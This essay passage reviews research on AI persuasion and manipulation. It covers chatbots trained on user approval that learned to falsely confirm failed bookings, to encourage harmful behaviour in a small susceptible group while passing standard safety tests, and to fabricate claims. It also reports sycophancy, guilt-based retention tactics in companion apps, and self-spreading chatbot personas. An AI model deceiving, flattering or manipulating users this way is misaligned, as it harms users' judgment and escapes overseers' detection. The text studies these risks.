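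### Small models trained to persuade

A more recent experiment tested a small model without a judge. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. Some texts came from versions of Llama-3.1-8B, some came from GPT-4, and some were neutral. The models' texts were adapted to each reader's age, politics and values.

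Training the small model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments produced no detectable additional increase. GPT-4's texts changed readers' views no more than the neutral texts did.

In the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, a specialised small model appeared to beat GPT-4, a far larger general one. This makes it more plausible that training alone can make a small model more persuasive, but it is much weaker evidence than the larger experiments. GPT-4's complete failure is hard to reconcile with the single-message study, in which GPT-4-Turbo was among the most persuasive models. The small model's gain is also hard to interpret because, before its persuasive training, the model had been trained on conspiracy texts and may have been unusually bad at arguing. The effect of the training depended on what people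 thought beforehand, and Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their plans in advance.

An optimiser can also train on simulated people. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters earned rewards for changing the beliefs of simulated receivers. When the receiver was stubborn, the 8-billion-parameter model's score for shifting beliefs rose from 0.37 to 0.86. The models also learned to make things up, and in one set of tests their fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

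This doesn't show that they would persuade people better. An optimiser that trains against a simulation may exploit the simulation's faults, as an image generator may exploit errors in a model that predicts brain scans. A simulated receiver that can't check facts may reward fabrication more than a person would.

### More claims, fewer of them true

In the 2025 conversations, models were only slightly more persuasive when they had information about the person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some conditions also details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than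 its untailored ones.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear advantage for tailored messages. They also found none for interactive messages, which conflicts with the 41% advantage for conversation. The conversation study's result is more convincing because its sample was much larger, but the advantage may depend on how the conversation works.

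Telling models to use facts and evidence helped much more than personalisation. It made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim went with an estimated gain of 0.30 points.

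This advice doesn't work for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found no overall benefit from the same kind of instruction. It made the Claude models and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models much less so. With a plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to take concrete action, and conversations with more of these appeals tended to change attitudes more.

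Models that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones. In fact-checking, 81% of the claims in the 2025 conversations were rated accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. Larger models were not always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

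The false claims may not be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model may make false claims just because it has to produce more claims than it can support. These claims still affect whether the persuasion counts as manipulation. Good evidence may leave someone better off for having changed their mind, but a person who does so after hearing 25 claims, ten of them false, has been badly served even if it was the other 15 that persuaded them.

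### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared some of the most capable models with expert human persuaders in experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than that.

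Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Coaching did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds. So in another condition, the researchers made the AI write roughly 51 words and take roughly 92 seconds per message. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

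The number of claims also predicted how persuasive the different groups of people and AI systems were, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. People seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones, since their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

The advantage extended to a small financial decision in a separate experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

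### Whether speed counts as capability

People don't usually count writing speed as intelligence, and a faster model doesn't necessarily understand its listener any better. Its advantage resembles that of the cuckoo chick, which gets as much food as a whole brood by calling faster than a brood does. A small model can write faster than a large one on the same computer because it needs fewer calculations per word.

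But speed helps a model persuade only if it has relevant claims to make. ELIZA answered quickly but made no claims, and the smallest model in the single-message study produced incoherent text, which more speed would not have fixed. Unlike a begging chick, which can repeat the same call, a persuader needs a new and relevant claim each time. To make 37 claims in a conversation, a model has to know a good deal about the issue or be able to invent plausible substitutes.

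When limited to human speed and message length, the AI still tied with coached elite debaters. Speed and length together explain its lead over them, but not how it reached their level. Because the experiment limited both at once, we can't tell which mattered more. Long messages might have worked just as well after a 92-second wait.

Part of the gap may also come from the rules, which did not let the debaters paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared paragraphs could make many more claims per minute with no more skill.

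All the AI systems in this experiment were among the most capable of their time. Nobody tested a small model against the debaters, either slowed down or at full speed, so it remains unclear how far speed could make up for a small model's more limited knowledge.

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants in the 2025 study again a month after their short conversations with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

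In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the debater study about the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

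These experiments measured the small models' effects only through ratings that people gave right after reading a message or finishing a conversation, and none tested covert persuasion over several weeks. If Llama-3.1-8B's effect faded as GPT-4o's did, the 9 points it achieved with its judge's help would shrink to between 3 and 4 within a month.

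## Chatbots shaped by user approval

The reward model that made Llama-3.1-8B more persuasive predicted how far each reply would change someone's opinion, because the researchers wanted to change opinions. Companies that run chatbots mostly want replies that people like, and many put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each one. Training a model on these ratings makes it more likely to produce replies like the ones users approved. A user may approve of a reply because it fixed a fault in their business plan or because it called a hopeless plan brilliant. Training reinforces both kinds of reply, since a thumbs-up doesn't record the user's reason.

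### A model trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what can happen when a chatbot is trained on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model of about 8 billion parameters that already behaved safely in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the team collected rated conversations and adjusted the model towards the approved replies and away from the disapproved ones. They then repeated the process with the new version.

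In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the users could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it told them the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who felt an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When these users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them.

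The team then divided the therapy users into two groups. Descriptions of the first group implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Users in the second group seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice.

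Simple arithmetic shows why training favours this. Suppose that 2% of users approve only of harmful encouragement and 98% approve only of good advice. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice wins approval 98% of the time. If it instead encourages a share t of the susceptible users, and by mistake a share f of the others, its approval rate is

0.98(1 − f) + 0.02t

This is higher than 98% only if f is less than t/49. Even a chatbot that recognised every susceptible user would lose approval overall if it misjudged more than about one in 49 of the others. Targeting a small minority therefore requires accurate recognition, which ELIZA's keywords could hardly provide. The 8-billion-parameter model could recognise susceptible users because the two groups' descriptions differed consistently. Williams and colleagues report that this difference didn't have to be about gullibility.

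Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible from the original model. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. In the booking setting, however, the filter stopped the false confirmations and left the chatbot steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

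When the team had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. Either way, the ratings were enough to produce manipulation that nobody had asked for.

No real people took part in these experiments, because Williams and colleagues thought that repeatedly releasing such models to the public would be expensive and possibly unethical. The researchers set up the simulated therapy users to approve of harmful encouragement. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns if some users behave this way, but not how many real users do.

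### Approval from real people

Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time. In that study, training on approval led models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. The raters were real people, unlike the users in the simulated therapy, but the stakes were lower.

There is also some evidence that people approve of replies that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing that the user was the victim of an elaborate plot. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for distortion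 received a thumbs-up more often than average. However, people who rate conversations may not be typical, and some may want to be told what to do.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a chatbot on the approval of its real users. Users can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict hearts, then used it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without them, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100.

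This version was also more cheerful and overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!". Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received a heart. The reward model learned this association, whether or not people liked the goodbye itself. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not tried to leave.

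An unwanted goodbye does little harm, but the chatbot's helpfulness scores also fell. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the new replies changed anyone's judgment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

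OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how a small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose that an honest reply scores 0.80 on the main signal and 0.50 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.75 and 0.70. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply wins when

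0.75(1 − w) + 0.70w > 0.80(1 − w) + 0.50w

which is true for any w above 0.2. At a weight of 0.15, training favours honesty, and at 0.25 it favours flattery, although neither reply has changed.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no results from removing the changes one at a time. The ratings probably contributed, but how much is unknown. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to make the flattery worse.

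User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The updated model flattered users in general, and OpenAI noticed within days of the full release. If it had flattered only 2% of them, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, averages across all users would have been much less likely to reveal the flattery.

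### What flattery does to judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

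The team had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which endorsed what some of them had done but not what others had. People who received the endorsement rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who did not. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship.

The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single reply. Some believed a person had written the reply, and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted the writer less, but the reply changed their judgment just as much. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

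Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The differences therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, so we can't tell how much flattery alone affected people. The experiments also measured what people intended to do about a conflict, but not whether they did it.

Participants rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would therefore reinforce replies that made people less willing to apologise.

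Repeated agreement could have a larger effect if people treat it as evidence. Suppose that someone thinks a theory is 60% likely to be true, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and that each time the chatbot agrees, they double the odds. After five replies, the odds are

1.5 × 2⁵ = 48 to 1

or about 98%. If the chatbot would have agreed whatever the truth was, the person has learned nothing.

Knowing about flattery helps, but may not fully protect users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly rational users who suspect the chatbot may be flattering them and learn from its replies how often it does. These users become convinced of false beliefs much less often than users who suspect nothing, but some still do. Extreme flattery is less dangerous to them because they soon detect it and stop trusting the chatbot.

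Real people may be less alert to flattery. In the small experiment reported in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one more flattering than the other. They noticed that the less flattering one offered more alternative ideas, but rated the two similarly on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability.

### Is a flattering chatbot a supernormal stimulus?

People sometimes describe chatbots as supernormal stimuli, meaning that they offer more agreement and attention than any friend would. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested did agree more than people do, and participants preferred the flattering version. The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they don't show whether people respond more strongly to a chatbot's approval or a friend's. Participants did like the same reply more when they believed a person had written it.

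A better test would increase the flattery step by step, starting from the amount a friend might give, and record the level at which people stopped preferring more. Gull chicks pecked less at a rod once it became too thick, and people may likewise lose interest in praise that is too lavish.

### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, and so have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps respond when users try to leave. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times for each app and counted the replies that used guilt, neediness or similar pressure to keep the user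 there:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five average 37.4%. The result for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app doesn't have to behave this way.

The team then tested these tactics on 1,161 people, who each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The companion replied with one of six fixed lines, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

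| The companion's reply | Further messages sent, on average | Further time spent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| It needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| The user has not given it an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| It wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

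The last line worked best because it made people curious. The other lines prompted some people to reply in anger, and enjoyment explained none of the increases. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three quarters, people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

A single scripted sentence delayed people from leaving, much like the robot Nao's plea not to be switched off, although GPT-4 handled the rest of the conversation. A delay of a minute or so is small, and the company may lose users over it, since the same tactics made people in a later experiment feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app. Many users also never encounter these tactics, which follow a goodbye, because only 12% to 23% of the conversations in three sets of chatbot records contained one.

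The audit can't show why the apps replied as they did. Developers may have asked for clingy characters, users may have written them, or training may have favoured whatever kept people talking. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often because its training rewarded replies that users marked with a heart. Training that rewarded time spent chatting would instead favour replies that prolonged the conversation.

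### Personas that users help to spread

In 2025 some ChatGPT users began reporting that they had "awakened" a conscious being in the chatbot. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched Reddit for these users and recorded 115 cases. Many of the personas wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Their users posted the personas' manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. They also shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which store enough information to recreate a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

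Lopez considers most of these personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforce their users' false beliefs, but describes many others as harmless and some as helpful. As with biological parasites, the term doesn't imply intention. The flattering update of late April can't have started the trend, because cases had already surged early that month. Lopez suspects an update released on 27 March.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas (2026) argued that the replicator is the pattern of text, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A pattern spreads if it leads people and models to reproduce it, whatever the persona says it wants. A persona could therefore sincerely ask for friendship and peaceful coexistence while the pattern behind it harms the people who spread it.

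Douglas also predicted that such patterns would evolve differently depending on how they spread. Those that depend on a long relationship with one user should become less harmful, because they need that user to keep functioning. Those that spread through public posts can do more harm and still survive, and those that spread through the training data of future models can do the most. Douglas therefore expected distinct strains to appear within about a year. He said it would count against the theory if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, or if the same ones often spread by several routes.

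By December 2026, there was no clear sign of distinct strains, though nobody seems to have surveyed the personas systematically. Lopez's original cases fit the prediction poorly, because the same user often spread seeds, built a website and posted manifestos meant for future training data. The number of cases also seems to have fallen. When Lopez rechecked the original cases in December 2025, only about half were still active. The moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk later estimated that the forum was getting a third to a half as many such posts as before. Douglas had said that strains might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, but that parasitology would then be of little use for predicting it.

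Critics object that users, unlike a parasite's host, choose to take part. Someone who believes that a persona is conscious may see spreading its seeds as a good deed. Lopez replies that a user's consent doesn't affect whether the persona behaves like a parasite. That is reasonable, since a fraudster's victim also chooses to transfer the money. But calling the persona a parasite doesn't explain why users take part. Lopez suspects that many enjoy feeling important.

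The evidence is also anecdotal. Lopez could find only people who posted publicly, and had to judge from their posts whether a persona was harming them. Lopez's estimate of the total, from about 2,000 to tens of thousands of people, is a guess.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o's training rewarded mystical, flattering replies to people who liked them, much as the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Nobody has shown this, but it would explain why nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o and why they became rarer after OpenAI retired it. The available figures are too rough to show whether the decline began with the retirement or before it.

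If the text pattern can spread by itself, it should keep spreading after the loss of one model, because seeds also work on other models. If GPT-4o's training was the main cause, new cases should stay rare until a company trains another model in a similar way.

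## What the cases share, and why people are harder to steer

The seeds that spread chatbot personas depend on users to copy them, much as an orchid depends on wasps to carry its pollen. The table compares all eight groups of cases in the same terms.

| Case | Channel | Response exploited | What tuned the signal | Feedback | What the manipulator controls | How receivers resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
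| Mating signals of frogs, fish and mites | Sound, sight, vibration | Older preferences and hunting responses | Natural selection | Matings | Its own call or display | Evolve to tell mates from food |
| Orchids | Scent, then sight and touch | Males' response to a female's scent | Natural selection | Seeds | Its own scent and shape | Learn to avoid the flower or the place |
| Cuckoo chicks | Sound and sight | Parents' rule for feeding a brood | Natural selection, and perhaps trial and error by some chicks | Survival, food | Its begging, and who else is in the nest | Reject eggs, or in a few species chicks |
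| Parasites | Chemicals inside the body | Existing behaviour, such as climbing | Natural selection | Spread to new hosts | Part of the host's chemistry | Immune defences |
| ELIZA and Nao | Typed text, speech | Habit of crediting a speaker with reasons and feelings | Human guesswork | None | Its next line | Get used to it, or ignore the plea |
| Tuned images, games and rankings | Sight | Visual features, habits of choice, trust in top results | Training on a substitute for a person, or a researcher's choice of order | Recorded responses, or none | The picture, the rewards or the order | Look for longer, use other sources |
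| Small language models | Text | Readiness to accept relevant claims | Training on human writing, sometimes with a larger model picking replies | Ratings of agreement | The arguments | Object, forget, hear the other side |
| Chatbots trained on approval | Text | Liking for agreement | Post-training on users' ratings | Thumbs-up, hearts | Every reply | Notice the flattery, or leave |

In every row, the manipulator has access to the receiver, the receiver has a response to exploit, and the signal fits that response. The manipulation fails if any of the three is missing. Barn swallows could hear the cuckoo's call but brought no extra food. Wasps that readily visit one form of *Drakaea livida* ignored the other two forms, whose scent did not fit.

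The fit can come from luck, as with the beer bottle, or from a good guess, as with ELIZA. In most of the other cases, an optimiser produced it. The manipulator doesn't need to know anything about the receiver. The language models come closest to an exception, because they need something new and relevant to say at every turn.

The biological and artificial optimisers differ in a way the feedback column doesn't show. In natural selection, the feedback is the manipulator's actual benefit, such as seeds or surviving chicks. A company usually optimises for a measure that only tends to correlate with what it wants, which is how Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

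### Where the intelligence sits

The main objection to this comparison is that the orchid shows only that the intelligent work can happen in advance. An orchid is simple, but it is the product of natural selection among an enormous number of earlier flowers. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about locks can open a door with a copied key only because a locksmith did the hard part earlier.

The objection is right that the orchid's scent contains information about wasps, and that the information had to come from somewhere. Selection can also seem like a kind of mind. *Natural selection according to Darwin* points out that Darwin himself, in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, habitually wrote as if selection were an intelligent agent, "intently watching each slight alteration".

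The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), argues that this gets Darwin's discovery backwards. His title comes from a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic described the theory correctly but was wrong to find it absurd. He sees a parallel in Alan Turing's work. Before Turing, "computers" were people, many with mathematics degrees. Turing showed that a machine could do their calculations without knowing what arithmetic is, which Dennett calls competence without comprehension.

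One of Dennett's examples is the caddis fly larva, which builds a sieve to catch food in running water. The sieve shares many features with a lobster trap, for the same reasons. The people who make lobster traps mostly know those reasons, but nothing in the larva or in natural selection represents them. Dennett calls them "free-floating rationales". A cuckoo chick likewise benefits from pushing eggs out of the nest and doesn't need to know why it does so.

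Understanding should add, among other things, the ability to predict how a receiver will respond to something nobody has tried, so we can test this reply by looking for that ability. Natural selection lacks it, because a new scent has to grow on a real flower before any wasp can respond to it. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained against a standard learning formula was similarly limited, since it had much less effect on imitation people. Someone who understood why a player returns to a square could have adapted to both opponents.

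The distinction is less clear for some machines. Dennett himself says that the more competent a system becomes, the less persuasive it is to insist that it comprehends nothing. He thinks comprehension is made of parts that don't comprehend, with no sharp line where it begins. The imitation network in the same experiment could predict a player's next move, which is a small part of what we mean by understanding someone. "Blind" therefore describes natural selection and A/B tests better than it describes a program that practises on a model of its target.

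The distinction between planned and unplanned design is also blurry for things people make. Dennett has contrasted a termite mound, which nobody planned, with Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, which Gaudí thought out beforehand. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that this removes the far-sighted designer from nature but keeps one for everything people make. Dennett does allow that some features of lobster traps may have come from centuries of trial and error. A telephone fraudster's script could develop the same way, if callers keep the lines that work and drop the ones that make people hang up.

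The reply therefore refutes the claim that something must have understood the receiver. It doesn't show that manipulation takes few resources, because a search without understanding needs a great many trials, and each trial needs either a real receiver or a good substitute for one.

### How many people a blind search needs

Suppose that 5% of a web shop's visitors press a button, and the shop wants to know whether a new wording raises this to 6%. Avast's *Sample size* gives the usual rule for an A/B test. Rounded slightly, the number of people who must see each version is

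n = 16 × σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and σ² is the variance of the response. For a yes-or-no response with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which here is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The 16 comes from two conventions: the test should give a false alarm only 5% of the time when the versions are equally good, and should detect a real difference of size δ 80% of the time. The shop needs

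16 × 0.0475 / 0.01² = 7,600 people per version

To detect half that gain, a rise from 5% to 5.5%, it needs

16 × 0.0475 / 0.005² = 30,400 people per version

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many people, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The first test takes 15,200 people across both versions. A site with a million visitors a day could run about 65 such tests daily, using each visitor once. A fraudster who made 50 calls a day would need 304 days to run one.

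Small changes can add up quickly if each one helps by itself. A message with ten features, each in two versions, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible forms. Testing each form on 7,600 people would take nearly 8 million people. Testing one feature at a time and keeping the better version would take ten tests of two versions each, or about 152,000 people. But this shortcut can miss features that work only in combination. On the plastic flowers that Phillips and colleagues made, the aldehydes did very little without the acid, so an optimiser that tried the aldehydes first would probably have discarded them.

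The shop's numbers also depend on responses that are quick and countable, since a server can record a press at once and for almost nothing. Opinions are much harder to collect. Suppose that people's ratings of a policy have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, and someone wants to detect a difference of 1 point between two messages. Each message then needs

16 × 25² / 1² = 10,000 people

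all of whom must answer a survey. If the aim is a change that lasts a month, they must answer it a month later, and the optimiser has to wait that long before its next step. It is much easier to optimise for clicks, hearts or minutes, which may have little to do with what anyone believes.

In politics, testing can still work better than insight when someone pays for it. Working America, an American organisation that sends canvassers door to door, ran early experiments to find out which voters its conversations persuaded. A brief for the Scholars Strategy Network reports that in one state, using the results to choose whom to visit gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than relying on polls, past experience and intuition. However, Kalla and Broockman (2017) found in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* that this approach works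 only in some elections, and only for campaigns with considerable money and skill.

A large audience can therefore make up for a lack of insight when responses are quick and countable. Many choices, such as whether to click, meet those conditions, but few considered beliefs do.

### How people check what they hear

A male wasp can learn to avoid a patch of orchids, but he can't tell other wasps about it. Someone who has just lost money to a fake bank official can warn the whole family the same evening. People can also check such a person's story by phoning the bank on another number. Most animals in these cases have nothing comparable, and many of their defences take generations to evolve.

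*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) is named for the mental mechanisms that protect people from being misinformed by others. Sperber and colleagues argue that human communication could not have lasted without these mechanisms, because if listeners believed everything, speakers would often gain by lying, and listening would stop being worthwhile. People still trust each other most of the time. The paper compares this to walking down a busy street, where we move confidently among strangers because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else.

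Vigilance applies to the source and the content of a message. A good source knows the facts and is willing to share them honestly. To check the content, listeners compare it with what they already believe. This takes little extra effort, because understanding a message brings related beliefs to mind. If a caller says the bank has frozen your account, you may remember that you paid for lunch with your card an hour ago. You then have to doubt either the caller or your memory.

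This works only because people can understand a message without accepting it. It is doubtful whether other animals can. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop reacting to the alarm calls of an individual that has given several false ones, which looks like disbelief. Sperber and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that the monkeys come to treat that individual's calls as noise.

Some psychologists think people automatically accept what they hear and reject it only afterwards, if at all. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, participants read statements about invented-looking Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by a signal that each was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. But learning that a Monishna is not a star gave participants no useful information, so they had no reason to care. When Uri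 Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. People may be careless mainly about things that make no difference to them, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from games about coloured squares.

Children start checking what they are told at an early age. At 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and by the age of two they often correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. They also consider what others have told them about an informant's character, so a warning can protect them from someone who has never deceived them. By four, they can predict that a dishonest person will say something false.

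Adults' vigilance has weaknesses too. People are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even with training, and even when the liar is three years old. They also judge faces very fast. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, ratings of trustworthiness after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Hearing a rumour from ten people is hardly better evidence than hearing it once if all ten got it from the same source, even though it seems like strong evidence.

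Vigilance also gives speakers a reason to argue, because listeners who don't trust a speaker can still assess the speaker's reasons for themselves. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think the main function of reasoning is to help speakers convince wary listeners and to help listeners decide when to be convinced. A dishonest speaker can also use argument this way, by starting from plausible false premises.

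In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than commonly supposed, and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers. He prefers the term "open vigilance" for the mechanisms that guard people against being misled, because they also let people change their minds when they get good evidence.

Mercier argues that some advertising works even though buyers aren't gullible. If two brands of toothpaste are practically identical, a buyer loses nothing by letting a pleasant advert decide, although the choice matters a great deal to the companies. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts this but points out that a readiness to follow small cues also gives manipulators an opportunity. The objection is fair, because the same habit may be costly when a buyer is choosing between two loans.

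### What 49 campaign experiments found

Political campaigns are a good test of Mercier's claim, because they spend a lot of money on persuasion and researchers can assign contact at random. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. The existing studies covered post, phone calls, home visits and advertising, and gave these average effects on the vote:

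| Election and timing | Effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

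In the first row, campaigns persuaded about one voter in 800, an effect Kalla and Broockman treat as zero. The estimate in the second row would be clearly positive if one unusual study were excluded, but based on the third row, early gains seem to disappear before election day.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to what else voters know. Near a general election, voters have a party label to go by and have already heard most of the arguments from both sides, so a leaflet adds nothing new. In primaries and ballot measures, voters have no party label to guide them, so a campaign's message has more influence.

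Their own nine studies help rule out another explanation, that voters never notice campaign messages. Working America's canvassers spoke to voters face to face, so the voters did receive the message, but nearly all of these studies still found no effect on the final vote.

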